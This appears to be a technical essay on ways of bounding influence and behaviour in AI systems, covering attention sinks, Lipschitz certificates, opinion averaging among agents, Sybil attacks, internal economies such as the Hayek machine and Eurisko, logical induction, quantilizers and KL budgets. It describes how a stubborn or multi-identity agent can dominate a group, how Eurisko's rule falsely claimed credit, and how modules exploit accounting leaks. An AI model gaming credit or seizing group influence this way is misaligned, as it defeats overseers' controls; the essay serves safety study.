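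A gate can also remove the need for a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so a head could output almost nothing wherever its attention went. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model also predicted text better. They attribute the improvement to the extra non-linearity and to most of the gates being nearly closed. Rizwan and colleagues didn't see the gate remove the sink in their models, but those had only about a million parameters.

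An attention sink makes attention shares hard to interpret. If the start marker receives 80% of a head's attention, a safety instruction that receives 5% has a quarter of the remainder and may contribute more to the output than the marker does.

### Do attention weights show influence?

Researchers had a well-known dispute over this question in 2019, when many were using attention weights to explain models' predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. Recurrent networks read a text word by word. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. Agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the first measure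 was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to other words, including "was", gave the same prediction, so a reader who trusted the weights could have got two incompatible explanations of the same prediction.

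Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had found them by shuffling the original weights at random or by running a separate search for each text. A real model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights did about as well as one with learned weights, so changing the weights on those datasets could show very little. When they trained whole models to produce misleading weights, the results were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used the weights to guide a simpler model that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the misleading ones 0.700, which suggests that the original weights carried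 information about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only possible one.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a different measurement, the length of each value vector after it is multiplied by its weight. In the example with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the lengths are 0.99 and 10, which shows that the second token matters more. Gollapudi and colleagues' split applies a similar idea to a whole layer. With 10,000 documents, the right document received 0.18% of the attention, but its part of the output was about 0.7% as long as the whole.

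Even this measures only one layer's output. Later layers may leave that output unused or amplify it, and after the first layer each token's vector contains information from other tokens. A model can therefore follow an instruction even if its later layers give the instruction's own tokens no attention, because other tokens' vectors already contain the instruction's content.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from the finding that raw attention weights are often unreliable, and argues that any method based on them must account for the different roles of different heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the 2019 question to models that generate text. It redistributes 16–24% of the attention, then separately checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. A designer who guarantees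 a safety instruction a minimum share of attention would need the same separate check, because the guarantee covers only the weights.

### Bounds on sensitivity

A Lipschitz bound limits a network's sensitivity instead. A function f has a bound of K if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ K × distance between x and y.

With a bound of 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

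Bounds multiply when one layer feeds another. If the first layer has a bound of 2 and the second a bound of 3, an input change of 0.1 becomes at most 0.2 and then at most 0.6, so the pair has a bound of 6. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 1,024. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the smallest valid bound is the matrix's spectral norm. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so even a layer with a bound of 1 can double a change.

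Softmax attention weights always sum to 1, but no single bound on the output's sensitivity holds for all inputs. Suppose a head reads two tokens, one with key and value both 100 and the other with both −100. If the query is 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. If the query is 0.0001, the scores are 0.01 and −0.01, the weights are about 0.505 and 0.495, and the output is about 1. The output has moved about 10,000 times as far as the query, and replacing 100 with a larger number can make this ratio as large as we like.

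Sinks do reduce sensitivity in practice. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how the other tokens' vectors changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. But they measured this on particular prompts, which doesn't establish a bound.

### The certificate

A Lipschitz bound gives a certificate, which is a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter the decision. Suppose a classifier answers yes when f(x) is positive and no when it is negative, and f has a Lipschitz bound of 2. If f(x) = 0.6, an attacker has to lower f(x) by 0.6 to change the answer, which requires moving the input by at least 0.3. In general, if the bound is K, the decision stays the same for any change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/K.

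Prach and Lampert (2023) explain in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that, with more than two options, the certificate depends on the gap between the top two scores. If the vector of scores changes by at most K times the distance that the input moves, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × K times that distance. The decision therefore stays the same if the input moves less than gap/(√2 × K). With K = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 1.6, this distance is about 0.99.

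The certificate takes almost no extra computation and covers every attack within the certified distance, including attacks nobody has thought of. It applies to wrong decisions as well as right ones. If an agent responds to some input by deleting the user's backups, a certificate proves that the agent would also delete them for all sufficiently similar inputs.

### The price for language models

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose sensitivity to input changes is bounded by construction. They capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step and changed the scaling of attention. They also replaced the residual sum with a weighted average of the layer's input and output, so that a layer with a bound of 1 can no longer double a change in its input. A small model with a bound below 2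 reached 60% accuracy at predicting text from Shakespeare.

The sensitivity of larger models trained on internet text was much harder to bound. The comparison below uses models with 145 million parameters, and its baseline comes from NanoGPT, a public project that reproduces the early language model GPT-2.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
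| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

Matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. A bound that large is useless as a certificate because, even if the top score led by 100, it would cover input changes of only about 10^−262, far smaller than the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

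The true sensitivity is probably much lower. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers assumes that each layer amplifies a change as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Newhouse and colleagues point to the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from this worst case. But computing the exact sensitivity is intractable for large networks, so the lower value remains unproven. The weight constraints did keep training stable without the usual normalization layers, and the same architecture failed to train when the constraints were removed.

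Text also needs larger certificates than images do. The smallest substitution swaps one token for another, which moves the input by the distance between their vectors, so a certificate that covers less than this distance covers no substitutions. But a certificate large enough to cover every one-word substitution would be harmful, because "keep the backups" and "delete the backups" differ by one word and should lead to different actions.

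### Bounded networks can make any decision

Even a small, exact bound does little to restrict how a network can classify inputs. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that any classifier with two closed classes gives the same answers as the sign of some function with a Lipschitz bound of 1. A class is closed if it contains all its limit points, so no input in one class has inputs of the other class arbitrarily close to it.

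A short construction shows why. Let A be the inputs where the classifier says yes and B the inputs where it says no, and define

f(x) = ½ × (distance from x to B − distance from x to A).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount. Since f is half the difference between the distances, it also changes by at most that amount, so its bound is 1. If x is in A, its distance to A is 0 and its distance to B is positive, so f(x) is positive. If x is in B, f(x) is negative for the same reason. The argument doesn't depend on what the classes represent, so A could be the set of situations in which an agent deletes the backups.

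An existing network g with a Lipschitz bound of L can meet a bound of 1 without such a construction, if we divide its scores by L. The highest score stays highest, so the network's decisions don't change. Its resistance to attack doesn't change either, because the gaps between scores shrink by the same factor as the bound. For a model that samples its output, the division would make the probabilities more even, but the sampler can undo this by multiplying the scores by L. A Lipschitz bound on the scores therefore means little until we know how large the gaps are. As with the two-wire code, a system can satisfy the constraint exactly and behave as it did before.

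Training can find such functions too. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a bound of 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The network learned 99.96% of the random labels. They also trained another such network to reproduce the boundary of a snowflake-shaped fractal.

When the size of the output matters as well as its sign, bounding a network limits what it can express, since a function with a bound of 1 can't have a slope of 5. Eckstein (2020) proves in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* that networks with one hidden layer and a given bound can still approximate every function with that bound, as closely as we like, over any bounded region. Common designs are more limited because they require each layer to have a bound of 1 separately. Prach and Lampert show that such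 networks can't express a simple zigzag with slopes of 1, −1 and 1 if they use the popular ReLU or MaxMin activation functions, and they propose another activation function that fixes this for functions of one variable. The zigzag is no more dangerous than the functions those networks can express, so being unable to express it doesn't make them safer.

### Where a sensitivity bound helps

The bound limits how abruptly outputs can change, which helps when an attacker or a faulty sensor can alter an input slightly. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As the attacks on 2,000 test images grew larger, the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy.

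More robustness usually means less accuracy. Béthune and colleagues describe the functions with the largest average certificates, counting certificates for wrong answers as negative. They prove that for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, these functions are barely better than guessing. A setting in the training objective controls the balance between robustness and accuracy. With a suitable value, a small network with a bound of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in ten categories.

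A sensitivity bound restricts behaviour most directly when the network's output is the action. Suppose a network reads a car's distance from the kerb and outputs a steering angle, with a bound of 2 degrees per metre. A sensor error of 0.1 metres can change the angle by at most 0.2 degrees. If the reading changes by at most 0.5 metres between one step and the next, the angle changes by at most 1 degree per step, so the car can't swerve suddenly, though it can still steer gradually into an obstacle.

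## Fixed shares of influence among agents and sub-agents

A table whose rows each sum to 1 can describe either an attention head or a group of agents. For a group, each row lists one agent's influence weights, the shares it gives to the other agents' opinions and to its own. Whether fixing these shares stops any one agent from taking over the group depends on which totals the designer fixes and whether the agents use the weights they receive.

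### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all the current opinions:

agent i's new opinion = sum over all agents j of (weight that i gives j × j's opinion).

Suppose three agents estimate the probability that a software update is safe. They start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and use these weights:

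| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Column sum | 2 | ½ | ½ | |

Agent 1 keeps its opinion of 0.9 throughout. Agent 2 starts at 0.3 and halves its distance from 0.9 each round, moving to 0.6, then 0.75, then 0.825. Agent 3 does the same from 0. After ten rounds, both are within 0.001 of 0.9. Every row sums to 1, but the opinion they converge on depends entirely on agent 1's starting opinion. Normalizing the rows caps the total weight each agent gives to others' opinions, but not the total weight others give to its opinion.

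### When every agent has an equal share

If the columns also sum to 1, the table is doubly stochastic, like the mixing matrices that DeepSeek makes with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical theorem that, in this case, every agent ends at the plain average of the starting opinions if the network is connected and aperiodic. A network is connected if every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, perhaps through intermediaries. It is aperiodic if it has no fixed cycle, and a connected network meets this condition if at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight.

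As with the mixing of DeepSeek's streams, the average never changes, so the proof only needs to show that the agents' opinions converge. The two conditions on the network ensure that, after some fixed number of rounds, every agent's opinion includes at least some small share of every agent's earlier opinion. Over those rounds the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, and repeating the argument takes it to zero. The opinions therefore converge to the original average, in which each of the n agents has a share of 1/n.

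For example, suppose each of the three agents gives itself a weight of ½ and the other two ¼ each. The opinions 0.9, 0.3 and 0 become 0.525, 0.375 and 0.3 after one round, and they approach 0.4, the average of the starting values. Opinions may not converge if the network doesn't meet the conditions. Two agents that adopt each other's opinion every round will swap opinions forever, although their table is doubly stochastic.

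If ten agents have equal shares of influence and hold opinions between 0 and 1, changing one agent's starting opinion can move the result by at most 0.1. This guarantee protects the group only from a minority. If all ten agents start out wanting to delete the user's backups, they will still want to after any averaging with normalized rows, so by the o(C) test the rule excludes nothing that the members agree on.

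Equal shares can also make a group more accurate. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies agents that start with independent, noisy estimates of a true value and then average repeatedly. As the group grows, their opinions approach the true value if and only if the largest individual share of influence shrinks to zero. Equal shares meet this condition, since each of n agents has a share of 1/n. But the theorem assumes independent errors, and ten copies of one language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

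### An agent that won't update

The theorem about equal shares also assumes that every agent does the averaging. Suppose the designer assigns the weights of ½ and ¼ above, but agent 1 ignores them and keeps its opinion at 0.9. Its actual row is (1, 0, 0), and the first column sums to 1.5. The average opinion of the other two rises from 0.15 to about 0.86 in ten rounds and approaches 0.9.

Abedini and colleagues give the general result, which goes back to earlier work on opinion dynamics. If one agent never updates and all the others are willing to move, everyone connected to it converges on its opinion, even if they give it little weight. If each of the others gives it a weight of 1%, their distance from its opinion shrinks by about 1% per round, so they cover about 10% of the distance in ten rounds and half of it in 69. The weight determines how fast they converge, and a limit on the number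 of rounds would restrict the stubborn agent's influence more than a limit on its weight.

The result applies to good agents too. A designer could add a trusted monitor that never changes its view, and the monitor would eventually persuade every agent willing to change its own. If another agent holds the opposite view just as stubbornly, the rest generally settle somewhere between the two.

Real agents usually stay somewhat attached to their initial opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Abedini and colleagues use, models this by pulling each agent back towards its initial opinion in every round. A stubborn agent then has only partial influence on the result, and its share depends heavily on its position in the network. If everyone talks to everyone with equal weights, that share tends to zero as the group grows. If every message passes through the stubborn agent, its share stays large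 however many agents there are, and the weights make no difference because the others have nobody else to listen to.

Making agents more attached to their starting views protects the group but makes agreement harder. Abedini and colleagues instead propose adjusting the weights during the discussion, so that agents give less weight to members that seem untrustworthy. This worked well in their experiments, but it means that agents no longer have fixed, equal shares of influence.

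### One agent with several identities

An agent can also gain influence by appearing to be several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a Sybil attack and traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Douceur. Suppose four agents each have a quarter of the influence, and one of them joins under six more names. Each of the ten identities now has a tenth of the influence, and that agent controls seven of them, so it has 70%. The table can still be doubly stochastic, because the theorem gives equal shares to identities regardless of who controls them.

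Robots can also gain influence by using false identities. In the experiments from *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), a robot with k false identities can get up to k + 1 copies of its value into another robot's average. The paper's defence uses wireless signals to judge which identities to trust, but software agents may leave no such physical evidence.

Giving newcomers a very small share only raises the number of identities an attacker needs. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which every new identity starts with a minimum voting weight. If that weight is 1% of an established member's, 101 new identities outvote that member. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that creating another agent costs almost nothing and that a waiting period is a weak barrier against a patient attacker. A system that creates its own sub-agents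 could make them split their parent's share, the way budgets are divided in a delegation tree, but only if it knows which agents have the same parent.

Honest agents cause a similar problem when they all rely on the same evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about an unknown fact beyond the reports already received. In symbols, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the fact, R is the existing reports and Z is the new one.

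Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. With one report on a source document, the combined estimate's plausible range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the figure fell to 26.3%. The method treated every report as independent, so the range narrowed with each one even though the evidence hadn't changed.

The model's errors also tended to repeat, with a correlation of about 0.72 between separate readings of the same source. In Bara's mathematical model, averaging m readings with correlation ρ reduces error only as much as averaging m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent readings. At this correlation, 32 readings are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

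Comparing the reports doesn't solve the problem, because two identical reports may be copies or independent confirmations. Bara tried a program that groups similar reports and counts the groups. Changing how the reports presented their evidence changed the program's average count by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.040. To give equal shares to evidence, a system has to record where each report came from.

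### Experiments with language models

Language models don't calculate weighted averages when they talk to each other, so the theorems may not describe them. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using groups of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds, on one of eight topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on the topic.

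Yazici and colleagues assigned the weights through prompts. In the main experiments, they instructed "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to give 60%, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. A separate language model then scored every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

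The agents mostly came to agree. In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of their opinions fell roughly exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 315 experiments on all the topics, it averaged 0.083 at the end. It ended higher, at 0.165, when the prompts described the agents' characters without giving numerical weights, so stating the weights brought the agents closer together.

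The weights also predicted how quickly the agents agreed. In DeGroot's model, the speed depends on λ, the eigenvalue of the weight table with the second-largest absolute value. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ|) rounds, which is 6.6 rounds if λ = 0.9. The measured times closely matched this formula.

But the weights were almost useless for predicting what the agents would agree on. The model predicts that agents will settle on an average of their starting opinions, with more weight on the more central agents. This prediction missed by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 32% of cases it correctly identified whether agents ended up for, neutral or against, which is about as often as guessing would.

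The topic mattered much more. Yazici and colleagues ran another 150 experiments on bitcoin and veganism, starting each group with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. The researchers suggest that the models acquired these biases in training.

All 20 agents had the same training, which influenced them in every round much as a participant who never changed its mind would. Equalizing the agents' influence on one another can't remove that effect. The effect also explains why the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes a pull towards a prior belief, can fit such discussions when DeGroot's model can't. These results come mainly from one older language model and rely on scoring by another, though Yazici and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other language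 models.

### Who gains influence in a discussion

If nobody enforces the shares, the agents' discussion determines them. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and every agent could talk to every other. They fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to each discussion and calculated each agent's share of influence on the final answer.

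A few agents usually dominated, and which ones varied by question. An agent's confidence relative to the others best predicted its influence. Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly an agent's initial answer favoured some options over others. A statistical model using this and other features of the initial answers identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Influential agents also tended to be stubborn.

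Unequal influence often helped, because competent agents tended to have more of it. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One agent gives the right answer a probability of 90%, while four others each give it 10% and give the same wrong answer 60%. If all five agents have equal influence, the group gives the right answer 26% and that wrong answer 49%, so it chooses the wrong one. It would choose the right one if it followed its most confident member.

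Now suppose the confident agent is wrong and the other four are right. The group then reaches the right answer with equal shares, but not by following the confident agent. Bause and colleagues prove that following confidence beats fixed shares only if confidence is a good enough guide to competence. Fixed shares therefore protect a group from a confidently mistaken member, but prevent an unusually competent one from correcting the rest.

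### An economy inside one agent

A single agent can also consist of parts that compete for influence. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, proposed the Hayek machine, in which small programs called modules buy and sell control of the whole system. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, developed a later version. Each module has some money, and the system repeats the following auction:

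1. Each module simulates what it would do and estimates the value of the situation it would reach.
2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and takes control.
4. It acts, and keeps any reward that the outside world pays.
5. It receives the next winner's bid when it gives up control.

For example, suppose module A bought control for 4. Module B buys it from A for 7, C buys it from B for 9, and C finishes the task and earns a reward of 10. A profits by 3, B by 2 and C by 1. Only C receives the reward, but A and B also profit because they brought the task closer to completion. In an earlier paper, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum explains that the price of control comes to estimate the future reward.

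Every trade between modules conserves money, because one module receives exactly what another pays. The total still changes over the run, since rewards add money and a small tax on computation removes some. Rich modules create mutated copies of themselves and give them starting capital. The system removes any module whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic combine conservation of money with the rules that everything has an owner and all trades are voluntary. If a new module makes a profit and no other module accepts a loss, the profit must come from a larger total payment by the outside world, because trades between modules only move money around. A module that does accept losses eventually goes broke, so in the long run modules survive only by helping the system earn more.

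### Leaks and false credit

This argument fails if the system doesn't conserve money. Suppose a bug credits a seller with 7 whenever the buyer pays 6. Two modules can then sell control back and forth, creating 1 unit of money with each sale, without doing any of the task. Baum and Durdanovic ran versions of their system that broke conservation in various ways, and the system learned to exploit every way of creating money. When money drained out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random modules.

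They contrast their machine with several systems that don't enforce property rights, including Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new concepts and rules of thumb. Eurisko scored each rule's worth and recorded which rule had created each new concept. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes a rule whose score kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule found the highest-scoring concepts and listed itself as their creator.

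In the Hayek machine, a module can't gain credit this way because the credit has to come out of another account. But conservation isn't enough if modules can edit the accounts. A rule that can rewrite the list of creators could presumably also rewrite a list of bank balances. Lenat dealt with the problem by putting a small part of Eurisko's code where the rules couldn't change it.

### What the economy learned to do

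Baum and Durdanovic tested their system on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system has to copy the first stack by moving blocks one at a time among the other three, then declare that it has finished. It earns a reward only if the copy is right. In some runs it had a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct.

| Method | Height of the stacks it could copy |
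|---|---|
| Hayek machine with the counting function | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek machine without the function | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek machine with the winner drawn at random, in proportion to bids | Never more than 6 blocks |
| Neural network with the counting function | 8 blocks |
| Neural network without the function | 4 blocks |

The neural networks had a much simpler version of the task, in which they didn't have to declare that they had finished, and they did worse on the full version. The successful economies contained over 1,000 modules. Some removed wrong blocks, many added correct ones, and others declared the task complete. The random draw violated property rights because an owner could lose control even when it bid the most. This comparison shows that the auction rules mattered, but it tests ownership rather than conservation.

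When money is conserved, the modules come to do whatever the outside world rewards. If the world pays 10 for freeing disk space, a module that deletes the user's backups can earn the 10 without breaking any accounting rule. A module that checks whether the files are important earns nothing, pays tax on its computation and eventually disappears. The internal rules stop modules from cheating one another, so the system gets better at earning its reward, even if that reward is badly chosen.

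Eurisko shows that a system can stay within a budget and still find a strategy that nobody expected. In a 1981 war-game tournament, every player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet. Most players built about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, but Eurisko won easily with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. It won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules, and Johnson reports that they threatened to end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time.

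### Traders with capped losses

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an internal market to form beliefs rather than to choose actions. Its algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement, so a price of 30 cents means 30%. The traders are simple programs inside the algorithm that look for shares priced too high or too low.

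The algorithm caps each trader's losses by scaling down its trades. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and could already lose 60 cents on its existing shares. It orders two more shares at 40 cents each, which could lose it another 80 cents. The algorithm halves the order to one share, so the total possible loss is $1. The algorithm applies the cap to the worst outcome that the proofs found so far haven't ruled out.

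The main proof depends on the caps. The algorithm runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and combines all these versions into one large trader, with weights small enough that it can never lose more than $2. Then it sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can make almost no profit that day and at most $1 in total.

Suppose some trader could make unlimited profits while never risking as much as $5. Its $5 version would trade without interference, and its profits would grow without limit even with a small weight. The other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so they couldn't cancel out those profits. The combined trader would then make unlimited profits, which the prices prevent. So no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate efficiently can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

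Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits, although only about a tenth of them are 7s. A trader could sell these shares and gain an average of about 20 cents on each. The guarantee rules out unlimited profits of this kind, so the price has to approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the guarantee also makes the probabilities logically consistent in the limit, and that the algorithm learns many patterns long before it can prove the statements involved.

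The caps limit the damage any trader can do to the beliefs, but not what an agent does with those beliefs. An agent that knows which command deletes the backups can use that knowledge to avoid the command or to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their method "is not a decision-making algorithm". Most of their guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so a probability an agent relies on today could still be badly wrong.

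## Limits on departure from a baseline

The caps in a logical inductor protect an agent's beliefs but do not limit its choice of action. Three other constraints do limit that choice. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions that a trusted base policy might take. A KL budget limits how far the agent's overall behaviour can move from a base policy. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for each action that changes its power to achieve other goals. We can infer more about behaviour from these constraints than from a fixed attention total, because the first two bound the probabilities of actions and the third changes which action scores highest. How useful the constraints are depends on the baseline.

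### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. The problem with such agents is that the score usually leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer does the following:

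1. It starts from a base policy, such as a model of how likely a human is to take each action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction q of them, counted by their probability under the base policy.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

If several actions tie at the cutoff, the definition in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

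With q = 0.01, the actions that survive step 3 have a total base probability of 1%, so step 4 has to multiply each probability by 100 to make them sum to 1. Every other action drops to zero. The quantilizer therefore never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy would. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, and suppose it is never negative. Then

quantilizer's expected cost = sum of (its probability of a × c(a)) ≤ sum of (base probability of a ÷ q × c(a)) = (1/q) × base policy's expected cost.

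If the base policy does $2 of damage per decision on average, the 0.01-quantilizer does at most $200 per decision on average. The designer doesn't need to know which actions do the damage, or even what kind of damage it is.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base policy to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. If the heap has 10,000 apples, picking at random from the best-looking 100 gives at most a 1% chance of getting the rotten one. Picking the best-looking apple gives no such guarantee, because the rotten one might look best.

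No other rule gets more utility than the quantilizer under the same guarantee. Suppose the designer wants expected cost to stay within 100 times the base policy's for any cost function. Then no action can have more than 100 times its base probability, since all the cost might fall on that action. Utility is highest within this limit when the best actions get exactly 100 times their base probability and the rest get none, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability.

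### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The quantilizer's bound on expected cost is a multiple of the base policy's expected cost. If the base policy is a human operator with a one-in-a-million chance per decision of causing a billion-dollar accident, its expected cost is $1,000 per decision, and the quantilizer's limit is 100 times that, or $100,000.

The derivation also needs costs that are never negative. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have hidden benefits worth $100 and the other half do $100 of hidden damage. The average cost is zero, so a bound of 100 times the average is also zero, but a quantilizer might select only from the damaging half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows more generally that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score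 suggests. With no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base policy has any guarantee.

Repetition weakens the bound quickly. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as the base policy would, whereas quantilizing the pair as one choice limits the factor to 8. Suppose an agent chooses between buying and selling once a minute, and the base policy gives each a probability of 50%. Over 1,000 minutes, the agent can settle on any one of 2^1,000 sequences without more than doubling the probability of any single trade. If a sequence of trades is harmful as a whole, the limit on each trade doesn't prevent it. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, but then the agent has to sample and rank them.

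There is also a tension between safety and usefulness that I don't think any choice of q removes.

If the base policy would find a working solution only once in a billion tries, q must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find it, and the limit on harm becomes a billion times the base policy's harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the wider family of methods that make agents optimize less strongly, on the grounds that they restrict all planning and reduce performance too much. It prefers training that ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon.

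Building a quantilizer is also difficult. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor said that how to train one is an open problem. *explained simply quantilizers* offers a simple approximation, which is to sample N actions from the base policy and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, so taking the best of 100 has the same factor of 100 in its bound.

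Carey's experiments, now of mainly historical interest, used small networks and human demonstrations on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately wrong. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. On all three tasks, quantilizers beat agents that maximized the wrong score. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

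### KL budgets

A KL budget limits the total departure from the base policy instead of the increase in each action's probability. The KL divergence of a new policy from a base policy is

KL = sum over all possible runs of (new probability × ln(new probability ÷ base probability)).

To see what a budget implies about one event, such as deleting the user's backups, sort all runs into those where it happens and those where it doesn't. Merging runs into groups can't increase the divergence. If the event has probability b under the base policy and p under the new one, then

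p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ budget.

For an event that happens in 1 run in 1,000 under the base policy, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| New probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.76 |
| 9 in 10 | 5.89 |
| Certain | 6.91 |

An event that is impossible under the base policy would use an infinite amount of the budget, so any finite budget keeps it impossible. Other measures of distance lack this property. For example, a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance lets an agent move 10% of its probability onto an action that the base policy never takes.

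The divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Even a small allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, which is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain.

A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, from its base distribution, because every action it can take has 100 times its base probability. A 4.61-nat limit on divergence doesn't impose that 100-fold cap on each action, so a general policy under the limit can raise the probability of a 1-in-1,000 event to about 75%. The quantilizer can raise it to 10% at most.

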